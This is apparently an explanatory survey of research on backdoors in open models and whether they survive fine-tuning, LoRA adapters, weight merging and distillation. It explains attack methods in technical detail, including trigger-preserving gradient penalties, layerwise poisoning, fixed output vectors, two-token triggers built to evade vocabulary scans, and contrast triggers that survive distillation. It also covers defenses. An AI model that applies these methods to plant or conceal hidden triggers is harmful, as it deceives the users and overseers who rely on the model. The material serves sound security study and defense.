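# How backdoors spread through model merging, distillation and adapters

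## Backdoors and the ways open models are reused

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behavior in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger may be a rare word, a whole sentence, a writing style or, in an image, a small patch of pixels. Backdoors matter especially for open models, because anyone can download their weights (also called parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model does). People usually retrain these models on their own data, fit small add-ons to them, average them with other models or train a second model to imitate them, and many publish the result for others to alter again. A backdoor planted early in this chain may reach models whose makers have never heard of the attacker, or it may disappear along the way, depending a good deal on what each person in the chain did.

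Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained language models to name capital cities and to give the right answer even when the user suggests a wrong one. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put a short phrase before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user, right or wrong. If a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the finished model corrects them. If the phrase comes before the question, the model agrees instead. Without the phrase, the models answered about 88% of questions correctly, so an owner checking ordinary accuracy would not notice the backdoor.

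Training of this kind minimizes two losses at once. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write them as a sum, averaged over the training data:

L( f(x; θ), y ) + L( f(x′; θ), y_b )

Here x is an ordinary input and y is its correct answer, x′ is an input containing the trigger and y_b is the answer the attacker wants, θ is the weights, and L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. A single set of weights has to satisfy both terms, so the backdoor is not a separate module that someone could remove.

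### Measuring a backdoor

Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of inputs without it on which the model behaves the same way. For example, if a model shows the attacker's behavior on 960 of 1,000 inputs with the trigger and on 15 of 5,000 inputs without it, the ASR is 96% and the FTR is 0.3%.

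Those figures are realistic. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents that call software tools, used test sets of these sizes and reports ASRs above 94% in every configuration. Triggers of two or more words misfired on at most 0.3% of ordinary queries, and single-word triggers on about 1%. The lower rate matters to an attacker because, on a service that handles a million ordinary requests, even 0.3% means 3,000 unexplained incidents. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists a low FTR among the attacker's aims, along with a high ASR and undiminished quality on clean inputs.

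Attack success rates (ASRs) from different papers are not always comparable. For classifiers, for example, *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) excludes triggered inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class. If these were counted, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10% on ten equally common classes.

An outsider also cannot measure the attack success rate (ASR) of a suspect download without knowing the trigger. The trigger phrase in one of Khilar's models is four tokens long (tokens are the words or word pieces a language model reads), and the model's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences. Most ASRs in the literature therefore come from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves.

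### How one open model becomes another

The model at the start of a chain is the base model, and anything made from it is a derivative model. The simplest way to make a derivative is full fine-tuning, which continues training on new data and updates all the weights. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the result as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, the base model's weights plus a change that contains as many numbers as the base model. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters, so each fine-tuned version adds another 175 billion numbers to store.

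Hu and colleagues wanted to avoid that expense. Their method is the best-known form of parameter-efficient tuning, which trains a small set of added or selected parameters while the base model stays frozen. For a weight matrix W it learns two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is a small number that the user picks. The product BA has the same shape as W, but it can change W in at most r independent directions. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 8 as its example. At those sizes, W contains 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers. B and A contain 4096 × 8 = 32,768 each, for a total of 65,536, or about 0.4% as many as W.

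B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered base model, and a constant factor scales BA. On GPT-3, at rank 4 and with only two kinds of attention matrix adapted, LoRA cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Files this small are easy to share, and *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) describes how users share LoRA adapters on public platforms as plug-ins. Anyone who downloads an adapter can load it alongside the base model and remove it later, or permanently add BA to W. The merged model has the same shape and runs at the same speed as any other fine-tune.

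Model merging needs no training. It combines the weights of several models that share a base, and its basic unit is the task vector, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define as the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of its base. If θ_pre is the base and Δθ_i the task vector of the i-th fine-tune, then most merging methods fit one formula, which Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, set out:

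θ_merged = θ_pre + Σ λ_i Δθ_i

The number λ_i is the merging coefficient. In simple averaging, each of N models gets λ = 1/N, so the result is the mean of their weights. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) popularized this method for models fine-tuned on the same task. Task arithmetic instead applies the same λ to every vector, regardless of how many there are. Ilharco and colleagues choose λ by testing on held-out data, while Zhang and colleagues use 0.3.

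If a weight is 1.00 in the base model, 1.20 in one fine-tune and 0.90 in another, the task vectors' values for that weight are +0.20 and −0.10. Averaging the two fine-tunes gives 1.00 + ½(0.20 − 0.10) = 1.05, and task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.3 gives 1.00 + 0.3(0.20 − 0.10) = 1.03. More elaborate methods resolve conflicts between the vectors before adding them, or choose a separate coefficient for each layer.

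Wortsman and colleagues suggest that such crude arithmetic works because the models share an origin. Fine-tunes that start from one base model tend to end in the same low-error region, and models interpolated between them often perform as well as the originals or better. The results are strong enough to explain the method's popularity. When Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of task vectors for image classification, the merged model kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialized models. With eight tasks in one model, the best merge kept 91.2%.

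A less prominent experiment in the same paper matters more for security. The team searched Hugging Face, the largest public site for models, found 427 checkpoints (saved sets of weights) compatible with their own text models, and tried adding each one's task vector. The best choices raised accuracy by half a percentage point on average. Merging requires only weights, so people can merge models made by strangers, and Zhang and colleagues say that people commonly collect models for merging from open platforms.

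Distillation copies behavior and leaves the weights behind. A model called the student trains to imitate another, the teacher, and the student may be much smaller. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) trained the small model on the large one's probabilities for every possible answer, after flattening them somewhat so that the unlikely answers still carried information. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out what this means for models that produce text, and distinguished two objectives that are both still in use. In logit distillation the student matches the teacher's probabilities for each next token:

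L_logit = − Σ_j Σ_k q(k | c_j) log p(k | c_j)

The teacher's probability for token k is q and the student's is p. The context c_j consists of the prompt and all the text before position j, and the inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In sequence distillation the teacher first writes a text ŷ, and the student trains on it as it would on any other text:

L_seq = − Σ_j log p(ŷ_j | c_j)

If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, logit distillation trains the student on all three numbers, while sequence distillation trains it only on the one token that appears in the teacher's text. Over a whole sentence, this loses a lot of information. In Kim and Rush's German–English experiments, the translation the teacher wrote accounted on average for only 1.3% of the probability the teacher assigned across all possible translations. Sequence distillation is still easier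 to apply because it needs only the teacher's output. A later variant, on-policy distillation, compares the teacher's and student's probabilities on text that the student writes during training.

Developers of open models now routinely use distillation. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) write that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 used it to produce or improve the smaller models in those families.

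### What a download does not contain

Most of this traffic passes through model hubs, public sites where people upload and download models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face has been the main one since 2019. Each model there has a repository, which can hold the weights, configuration files, a license, links to datasets, test results and a model card, which is a page describing the model (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*). The model needs the weights to run, but all the information about its origin is stated by the uploader. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains how to name the base model and training datasets in the card. The site sorts derivatives into fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized copies (models compressed by storing each weight less precisely), but has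 no category for distilled models. The card is optional, according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*.

Many uploaders leave the fields empty. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that, of 1.92 million models on the site, 7.1% had a declared training dataset and 29.6% had a declared base model. Disclosure is more common when measured by downloads, which gives popular models more weight, but it is falling. Longpre and colleagues found that models that disclosed available training data drew 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

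Large developers also disclose little about training. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 27 open-weight releases against 24 requirements for disclosing how a base model was trained. The releases met 5.19 requirements on average, and none provided its training code or enough information to reproduce its data.

Full disclosure of training data would offer limited protection against backdoors. An uploader can train on a few undisclosed examples, so a published dataset does not prove that the published weights came from it alone. Even someone with the complete training data would still have to find the poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in models that summarize computer code and reached an attack success rate above 80% with 20 poisoned examples among 300,000. At such low poisoning rates, a widely used screening method for training data caught none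 of the poisoned examples.

### Where the backdoor sits

Any backdoor in a downloaded model must be somewhere in its weights, but it need not be in one place. Khilar found that comparing the early layers of a backdoored model with those of the base model can reveal a word of the trigger. Yet resetting every weight the method had examined to its original value left the attack success rate at 0.97. In a 32-layer model, the backdoor depended on the first eight layers together, but not on any block of four consecutive layers.

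Each way of reusing a model affects these scattered weights differently. Full fine-tuning can change any of them, but clean training data contain no triggered inputs, so they don't directly train the model to drop the backdoor. An adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged and adds its own, which may also carry a backdoor. Basic merging multiplies a whole task vector by one number, and if that number is small, too little of the backdoor may remain for the trigger to work. Distillation doesn't copy the teacher's weights, so the student can learn only what shows in the teacher's text or probabilities. A derivative model therefore inherits the original backdoor only if the link between trigger and behavior survives whatever the operation scales down or discards.

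## Poisoned base models under fine-tuning, 2017 to 2024

A neural network trained on a second task often loses much of its ability at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This gave people who downloaded open models reason to hope that a backdoor might also fade if they retrained a suspect model on clean data, in which the trigger never appeared.

An early test of this expectation used traffic signs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector on photographs of American signs, some of which carried a small sticker and a randomly chosen wrong label. The detector classified only 1.3% of stickered signs correctly. The team then simulated a user who downloads this detector and retrains it on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The Swedish model classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% of a model built the same way from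 a clean American detector. On stickered signs its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the model built from the clean detector. The backdoor had survived in a much weaker form, with the sticker lowering the Swedish model's accuracy by 13 points, compared with 85 for the American detector.

Even this partial survival was easy to achieve, because the user in the test retrained only the last three layers. The earlier, convolutional layers, which extract visual features from the image, stayed frozen. Freezing them is a popular shortcut when the old and new tasks are similar. The team had found three groups of neurons in those layers that fired only when the sticker was present, and because clean retraining did not change these layers, the same neurons fired in the Swedish model. When the team strengthened them before releasing the detector, accuracy fell to 45.1% on stickered signs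 and 68.3% on ordinary signs. A backdoor is harder to preserve when the user updates every weight, as people who fine-tuned language models usually did.

### Planning for the victim's training

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) studied that case in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* using BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT turns a passage into vectors rather than writing text, and the user adds a small classifier on top and trains the whole network on labeled examples. The attacker publishes poisoned BERT weights and has no control over what users do with them.

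Such an attacker wants the poisoning loss L_P, which measures how badly the trigger works, to be low after the victim's fine-tuning, but can only set the weights beforehand. Kurita and colleagues therefore ask what a single step of that fine-tuning does to the backdoor. If the victim minimizes a loss L_FT with learning rate η, then to a first approximation:

change in L_P ≈ −η ∇L_P · ∇L_FT

Suppose a model has just two weights, and the gradient of the poisoning loss is (1, 2) while that of the victim's loss is (1, −1). Their inner product is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step of the victim's training raises the poisoning loss by about 0.01, so the backdoor gets slightly weaker. The attack adds a penalty for exactly this situation:

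L_P(θ) + c · max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ))

The second term is zero unless the two gradients conflict, and the constant c sets its weight. Minimizing the sum moves the poisoned model toward weights where ordinary fine-tuning does not undo the backdoor, at least in its first steps. The attacker needs a substitute for the victim's data to estimate L_FT, and a public dataset for a similar task was usually close enough.

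The other half of the method is the choice and preparation of the trigger word. BERT stores an embedding, a vector of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary. A sentence uses only the embeddings of the tokens it contains, so the gradient for all the others is zero. If the victim's training data never contain the trigger word, fine-tuning leaves its embedding unchanged. Kurita and colleagues therefore choose rare words as triggers. Before poisoning the model, they replace the triggers' embeddings with the average embedding of words that already signal the desired label, such as "great" and "amazing" for a positive review. The protection from fine-tuning is only partial, because every clean example helps update the 12 layers that process the embedding, and the trigger works only if those layers still respond to it as the attacker intended.

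The backdoors survived fine-tuning with the usual settings. On short movie reviews, the full method kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% after clean fine-tuning, and the model classified about 92% of ordinary reviews correctly, against 92.9% for clean BERT. Plain data poisoning, without the penalty or the altered embeddings, also reached 100% in three of four settings, so fine-tuning often failed to remove even a crude backdoor. In toxicity detection, the full method reached an ASR of at least 96.7%. The attack was less effective on spam, perhaps because spam contains strong signals of its own. Even an attacker who had the victim's own dataset could get only 58% of spam past the filter without ruining the filter. The method also worked with the names of five technology companies as triggers, which suggests a commercial motive for this kind of attack.

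When the team raised the victim's learning rate two and a half times and cut the batch size from 32 to 8, the ASR of the full method on movie reviews fell to between 50% and 63%, and that of plain poisoning to between 10% and 40%. These rougher fine-tuning settings therefore offered partial protection, but they also lowered clean BERT's accuracy by two points.

Kurita and colleagues also proposed a check that doesn't require knowing the trigger. A user inserts each vocabulary word into sample texts and looks for rare words that flip the label unusually often. The planted words stood out in the sentiment and toxicity models, but less clearly in the spam filter.

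### Poisoning the early layers

The first layers of a language model hold fairly general knowledge about text, while the later layers adapt more to the task, so fine-tuning changes the later layers most. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) argued that this weakened earlier attacks, which computed the poisoning loss from the last layer's output and so placed the backdoor mostly in the later layers.

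To fix this, they computed the loss at every layer. During poisoning, they applied one shared classifier to the output of each layer and adjusted the weights until the trigger produced the target label at all of them. This forced the early layers to detect the trigger without relying on the later ones. After clean fine-tuning, they applied the classifier to each layer again and found that the backdoor was strong in the early layers and weaker only in the top few.

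Li and colleagues tested their layerwise attack at a learning rate of 0.0001, five times the standard rate in Kurita's experiments. On short movie reviews, the layerwise backdoor kept an attack success rate of 56.5%. Plain poisoning kept 12.0%, so it was nearly gone, since a clean model mistakenly gave the target label to 8.9% of the same reviews. Kurita's gradient penalty kept 18.0%, but Li and colleagues tested it without the altered embeddings that were part of Kurita's full method. The layerwise attack did poorly on long reviews when the attacker had poisoned the model with short ones. In reviews averaging 230 words, a single trigger changed the label only 15% of the time, and ten triggers raised this to 55.7%.

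In the same work, Li and colleagues undermined the vocabulary check by training the model to respond to a combination of two tokens but not to either one alone. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens contains 900 million ordered pairs, too many for a user to try one by one.

### Backdoors that need no target label

All these attackers had to guess the victim's task. A backdoor that makes a model label negative reviews as positive is of little use if the victim is sorting news by topic. In 2021 three groups found ways to avoid guessing, and two of them used nearly the same idea.

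A fine-tuned classifier has two parts, an encoder f that turns the input into a vector and a classifier g that turns the vector into a label, so its output is g(f(x)). The attacker controls f but cannot know g, which does not exist yet. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) introduced the neuron-level backdoor attack (NeuBA), which trains the encoder to produce one fixed vector v whenever a given trigger is present, regardless of the rest of the input. Any classifier later added to the encoder therefore gives every input containing that trigger the same label, g(v).

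The attacker does not know which label g(v) will be, so they plant several triggers with different vectors, hoping that each label gets at least one, and test them on the finished model. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) worked out how to choose the vectors. They called each one a predefined output representation (POR), and the attack is usually known by that name. A simple classifier computes Wv + b and chooses between two labels by the sign of the result. If Wv is 3 and b is 0.5, then v gives 3.5 and the opposite vector −v gives −2.5, so they get different labels. By spreading the vectors evenly in this way, Shen and colleagues covered on average 95% of the labels in a four-topic news task with eight triggers, but only 68% in a task with nine classes.

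Planting a POR requires no labels. The team made two copies of BERT and froze one as a reference. They trained the other to reproduce the reference's outputs on clean text, which kept its behavior there close to the original model's. On text with a trigger, they trained it to put the chosen vector in the position that classifiers read and to leave the other outputs unchanged. The researchers uploaded such models, openly marked as backdoored, to Hugging Face, which confirmed that the threat was serious.

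Zhang and colleagues showed that image models had the same weakness. They used small checkerboard patches as triggers, and after clean fine-tuning on three image tasks, the attack success rate was 100% for every label with two standard encoders, VGGNet and ViT. With BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, it was between 92% and 100%. These figures, averaged over five fine-tuning runs, overstate the attack's typical success because they count only the most successful trigger for each label. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the BERT model that Zhang's team had published and measured all six of its triggers. One still worked 98.7% of the time, but the average was 31.0%. Shen's team's own method averaged 78.3% with the same six triggers.

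The third attack, BadPre, is often grouped with these two, although it doesn't use a fixed vector. BERT learns language by filling in hidden words. *BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) continued this training on text containing triggers, with random words set as the correct answers. When a trigger appears, it spoils the model's representation of the whole passage, and any classifier built on the model tends to fail. *UOR* (2023) points out that the attack disrupts a model's performance but cannot steer it toward a chosen label.

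The disruption was large but uneven across ten tasks. With a trigger present, accuracy on movie reviews fell from 92.2% to 51.3%, close to chance, while the score for answering questions about a passage fell only from 75.0 to 60.9. When Chen and colleagues instead trained the model to fill gaps with the correct word's antonym, the backdoor did not carry over to later tasks. They suspect this is because antonyms occur in the same contexts, so learning to predict "cold" in place of "hot" barely changes how the model represents the sentence.

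*UOR* replaced the hand-picked vectors with positions learned during training. It trains the model to push triggered inputs away from the region where correctly labeled inputs lie.

### What clean training removes

To test how much clean data it takes to remove such a backdoor, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned BERT on between 1,000 and 512,000 Amazon reviews. Most triggers stayed effective on the smaller sets. Several weakened badly at around 128,000 reviews, and at 512,000 the attack no longer worked. Enough fine-tuning could therefore remove the backdoor, as previously expected, but most of the classification datasets the team found on Hugging Face had fewer than 100,000 examples. Repeating the same data was no substitute for adding more. Over 25 passes through a fixed set of reviews, the triggers weakened at first and then their effectiveness leveled off, presumably because the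 model had little left to learn from the data.

The kind of fine-tuning data also mattered, though findings conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that triggers that occurred in the fine-tuning data did far worse than those that did not, with an average ASR below 20% on a spam task. Triggers also became more reliable as their embeddings grew less similar to those of words in the data. These results fit the explanation Kurita and colleagues gave for rare words.

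Shen and colleagues, however, found that frequent appearance in the fine-tuning data did not by itself erase a trigger. They used ordinary English words as triggers and measured how many copies, on average, they had to insert into a review to change its label. The most common word, which occurred 40,124 times in the fine-tuning data, needed 1.72 copies, while a word that occurred 128 times needed 3.46. Relevance to the task weakened triggers more. In a model for judging reviews, the worst-performing word of praise or blame needed 14.8 copies, while neutral words needed between two and about four.

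The two results are compatible if what weakens a backdoor is clean training that works against the link between trigger and response, which a word's mere presence in the data need not do. Shen and colleagues noticed that the common word had to appear more than a few times in a normal review to set off the backdoor. Training on ordinary reviews therefore did little to make the model unlearn it. But a sentiment classifier has to learn exactly what a word like "terrible" implies, and learning this may overwrite the link the attacker planted.

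Another of their experiments shows that the backdoor was in the layers above the embeddings, so the untouched embedding cannot be the whole explanation. When they put the embeddings of a clean BERT into the poisoned model, triggered text still produced the attacker's vector almost exactly, but with poisoned embeddings in a clean model, the output did not resemble that vector. In the poisoned model, the position that classifiers read had come to give unusual attention to the trigger in those layers.

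Users who suspected a backdoor could also reset or prune parts of the model. Zhang and colleagues reset the last part of BERT to random values before fine-tuning. On movie reviews this cut the ASR from 100% to 58% for one label and from 93% to 7% for the other, but a similar reset had almost no effect on VGGNet. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs and then retrains the model, worked better overall. It left BERT with ASRs of 8.7% and 12.5% for the same two labels, and lowered its accuracy on clean reviews from 93.2% to 92.0%. One of the image backdoors still had an ASR of 82% after fine-pruning.

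Nearly all of this evidence comes from small classifiers that newer language models have largely replaced, so the exact rates should not be carried over to current models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested representative attacks under the same conditions and found that success depends heavily on the model and does not rise or fall steadily with its size. For example, attacks that edit weights directly worked on earlier models but were much less effective on modern open ones.

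### Freezing a poisoned base model

Parameter-efficient tuning, unlike full fine-tuning, leaves the base model's weights unchanged. If clean training removes a backdoor by altering the weights that hold it, freezing those weights should preserve it. Zhao, Gan and colleagues tested this in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024), using BERT, RoBERTa and the much larger LLaMA. They poisoned each model with one set of movie reviews and then tuned it on a clean set from another source. The trigger was a rare word, a fixed sentence or a particular sentence structure. They tried both LoRA and prompt tuning, which trains only a few vectors placed before the input like extra words.

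The table gives the ASR, in percent, after clean training.

| Base model | Trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Word | 78 | 100 | 99 |
| BERT | Sentence | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| BERT | Structure | 68 | 79 | 91 |
| RoBERTa | Word | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| RoBERTa | Sentence | 9 | 87 | 98 |
| RoBERTa | Structure | 58 | 71 | 81 |
| LLaMA | Word | 34 | 100 | 100 |
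| LLaMA | Sentence | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA | Structure | 47 | 71 | 95 |

Word and sentence triggers remained almost as effective after LoRA and prompt tuning. Structural triggers weakened more, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to similar sentence structures in the clean reviews. Training more parameters also weakened the backdoors. On RoBERTa, the attack success rate averaged over the three triggers was 90% after P-tuning v1, 59% after P-tuning v2, which trains more parameters, and 27% after full fine-tuning.

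Full fine-tuning did not reliably remove backdoors either. When the attacker had poisoned LLaMA using the same dataset that the victim later used for full fine-tuning, the sentence trigger still had an attack success rate of 99.7%, and the structural trigger 92.3%. An attacker who can guess which public dataset the victim will choose is therefore much more likely to succeed.

Zhao and colleagues based a defense on the backdoor's persistence. They tune a small set of parameters in a copy of the suspect model, using clean examples with random labels. The copy learns nothing useful about ordinary inputs, so with two classes its confidence in either answer stays near 50%. But the link between trigger and target label survives the tuning, so triggered inputs still get a confident answer. The defense rejects any input on which the copy's confidence exceeds a threshold, 70% in most of the experiments,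 and passes the rest to the user's own model.

With RoBERTa and LoRA, the defense reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of the word trigger from 99.7% to zero with almost no loss of accuracy. On BERT, the sentence trigger still succeeded 18% of the time, and accuracy on clean reviews fell from 92.5% to 86.3%. The structural trigger in LLaMA kept an ASR of 29%, or 55% when attacker and victim had used the same dataset. The defense filters inputs but doesn't remove the backdoor, and it requires a second model for every task.

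Kim, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Obliviate*, tried to neutralize the backdoor during tuning. They tested NeuBA, POR, BadPre and UOR, the four attacks that need no target label. Without a defense, POR reached an ASR of 100% on RoBERTa in all three tasks, whether they tuned with LoRA, small inserted layers or trained prefixes. They counted an attack as successful on an input if any of six triggers fooled the model. This measure favors the attacker but is reasonable, since an attacker can try all six.

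Their method adds two terms to the loss that the user minimizes:

L = L_task + a · L_amp + b · L_reg

The term L_amp rewards large weights in the newly trained parts. The user cannot change the poisoned base, but larger weights give the clean additions more influence relative to it. L_reg penalizes concentrated attention. In a transformer, the architecture behind all these language models, each position divides its attention among the tokens of the input, and triggers tend to attract an abnormally large share. The penalty is the Euclidean length of the list of shares. If four tokens get 0.25 each, the length is 0.5, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a length of about 0.97. Training on clean text with this penalty teaches the model to spread its attention, and it still does so when the text contains a trigger, so the user doesn't need to know what the trigger is.

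On RoBERTa, the two terms together reduced the ASR by 83.6% on average and accuracy by 0.78%. For POR under LoRA, the ASR fell from 100% to 9.0% on movie reviews and to 2.7% on news topics. Kim and colleagues also tested Zhao's filter against these attacks, with erratic results. Against POR under LoRA, it let through 56% of the attacks on movie reviews, 77% on news topics and almost none on hate speech. A likely reason is that these backdoors fix an internal vector instead of training the model toward a label, so the later classifier may not be unusually confident about triggered inputs.

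### Poisoning only the trained part

An attacker may also leave the base model clean and put the backdoor in the few parameters that parameter-efficient tuning adds. *PPT* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) did this with prompt tuning, training the prompt vectors on poisoned examples until they created a shortcut from a trigger word to the target label. Anyone who loads that prompt with the clean base model gets the backdoor, which disappears when the prompt is removed. *BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) targeted tasks with very few training examples, where ordinary poisoning works poorly. Its attack finds candidate triggers that already point toward the target label and selects a suitable one for each input, so the model has less to learn from the few examples.

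A backdoor is harder to plant in a small number of parameters because the same parameters also have to serve the clean task, and an update that helps one may harm the other. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *A Gradient Control Method for Backdoor Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, describe the two as competing tasks that converge at different speeds. They argue that this imbalance makes the backdoor easy to forget when a user continues tuning the same parameters on clean data. Their method made the backdoors more durable. It evens out the size of the gradients across layers and reduces conflicts in direction between the tasks, much as Kurita's penalty did for a whole model.

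Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, analysed the same issue mathematically for LoRA. They conclude that LoRA resists backdoor poisoning better than full fine-tuning does, but is more vulnerable to poisoning that merely degrades the model. Having fewer trainable parameters does seem to make a backdoor harder to plant, but only modestly, because a rule that links one word to one label needs few parameters. The attacks on prompts fitted such a rule into a few vectors. The benefit to a user also depends on where the poison is, since the small update that limits what an attacker can plant in an adapter also limits what a user training on clean data can do about a backdoor in the frozen base.

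## Distillation as a cleaning step and the attacks on it in image models

Distillation can avoid poisoned weights altogether, because the student model can start from random ones. Suppose a user downloads a backdoored image classifier and trains a new model to imitate it on clean pictures. Those pictures don't contain the trigger, so the student learns only from the teacher's normal outputs. Distillation therefore seemed to transfer the teacher's skill without the backdoor.

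Distillation removes conventional backdoors fairly well. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *INK*, planted four well-known backdoors in CIFAR-10 teachers, with attack success rates (ASRs) between 79% and 99%, and distilled each teacher in four different settings. No student had an ASR above 3.5%. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, ran a similar test with ten backdoors and 10,000 clean pictures. Seven of the ten students had an ASR below 5%, and the highest was 17.8%. These students were much less accurate than their teachers, scoring 69% to 79% on ordinary pictures compared with the teachers' 90% to 94%. They were smaller networks and had only a fifth of the usual training data.

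### Repairing a model with its own copy

A user with even less clean data cannot train a good student from scratch. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, therefore kept the backdoored model and used distillation to repair it, with 5% of the original training data. In their method the backdoored model is the student. The teacher is a copy of it that the user has first fine-tuned on the clean pictures. The user then freezes this copy and trains the original on the same pictures with the loss

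L = L_CE + β Σ_l ‖ A_T / ‖A_T‖ − A_S / ‖A_S‖ ‖

The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong labels. The second compares where in the picture the two networks respond, at several depths l, and β sets its weight. Each layer of an image network has many channels, and each channel is a grid of responses to one visual feature. The attention map A is the sum of the squared responses across channels, so it has one number for each position in the picture. Each map is then divided by its length. For example, a teacher map with values (3, 4) at two positions becomes (0.6, 0.8), and a student map of (0, 5) becomes (0, 1). Training reduces the distance between the two results, which is about 0.63 here.

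Adding up the channels to make attention maps was essential. When Li and colleagues compared individual channels instead, the ASR of a BadNets backdoor stayed at 98.4%, compared with 3.8% for attention maps. Clean pictures hardly activate the neurons that detect the trigger, so comparing individual channels gives the training little to correct. Li and colleagues suggest that the sum links the backdoor neurons to the others, so that training adjusts them even when they are inactive.

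Across six attacks, the method lowered the average ASR from 99.0% to 7.2% and accuracy from 83.5% to 80.8%. Fine-tuning alone on the same pictures left an ASR of 37.4%, and fine-pruning left 67.0%. With only 1% of the training data, the method left 35.9%. Li and colleagues chose β separately for each attack, which weakens the test because a user who knows nothing about the attack cannot do this. They recommend raising β until accuracy on clean pictures begins to fall.

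In *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to image encoders trained on unlabeled pictures. One attack they tested, BadEncoder, trains the encoder to give triggered pictures almost the same vector as pictures of the target class. With 5% of the clean pretraining data, attention distillation reduced BadEncoder's average ASR over three tasks from 99.2% to 27.5%, but also lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 69.5%. The ASR of a weaker attack that only poisoned the pretraining data fell from 62.0% to 9.3%.

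Individual results differed widely from the averages. BadEncoder's ASR fell to 6.4% on traffic signs but only to 51.7% on house numbers. Some of the remaining ASR is not due to the backdoor, because Han and colleagues also counted triggered pictures that already belonged to the target class. But when they replaced the poisoned student with a new encoder, first trained briefly on the clean pictures, the average ASR fell to 15.3% at nearly the same accuracy, so some of the backdoor had evidently survived in the old weights. Against BLTO, a newer attack that optimizes the trigger together with the encoder's representation, distillation lowered the ASR only from 52.5% to 41.0%.

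### Triggers that get past the filter

Ge and colleagues introduced the first attack on distillation itself in *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021). As Wang and Zhao explain in *BackWeak* (2025), the attacker simulates the victim's distillation with a stand-in student and tunes the trigger until images containing it receive the target label. The attacker then publishes the teacher, and the trigger should also work on students the attacker has never seen.

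INK needs no rehearsal. Its trigger is a property that some of the victim's own clean pictures already have, namely high contrast. The attack measures this by the variance of the brightness g over a picture's n pixels:

S = Σ (g_i − mean)² / (n − 1)

A backdoor can survive distillation on clean data if its trigger is high contrast. The attacker gives the target label to the pictures with the highest pixel variance in the teacher's training data, usually 1% of the total. For example, four pixels with brightness 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6 have a variance of 0.013, while pixels with brightness 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 have a variance of 0.21. When the victim distills this teacher on a clean dataset, some of the pictures naturally have high contrast, so the teacher assigns them the target label and the student learns the same rule. The attacker can later trigger the backdoor by raising the contrast of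 any picture.

On CIFAR-10, students of these teachers had attack success rates between 99.0% and 99.8%, even when the student had a different architecture or learned from a different dataset. On traffic signs, the rate was 85.3% in one setting and at least 99.9% in the other two. A variant in which the attacker leaves all the labels correct reached 94% to 99%.

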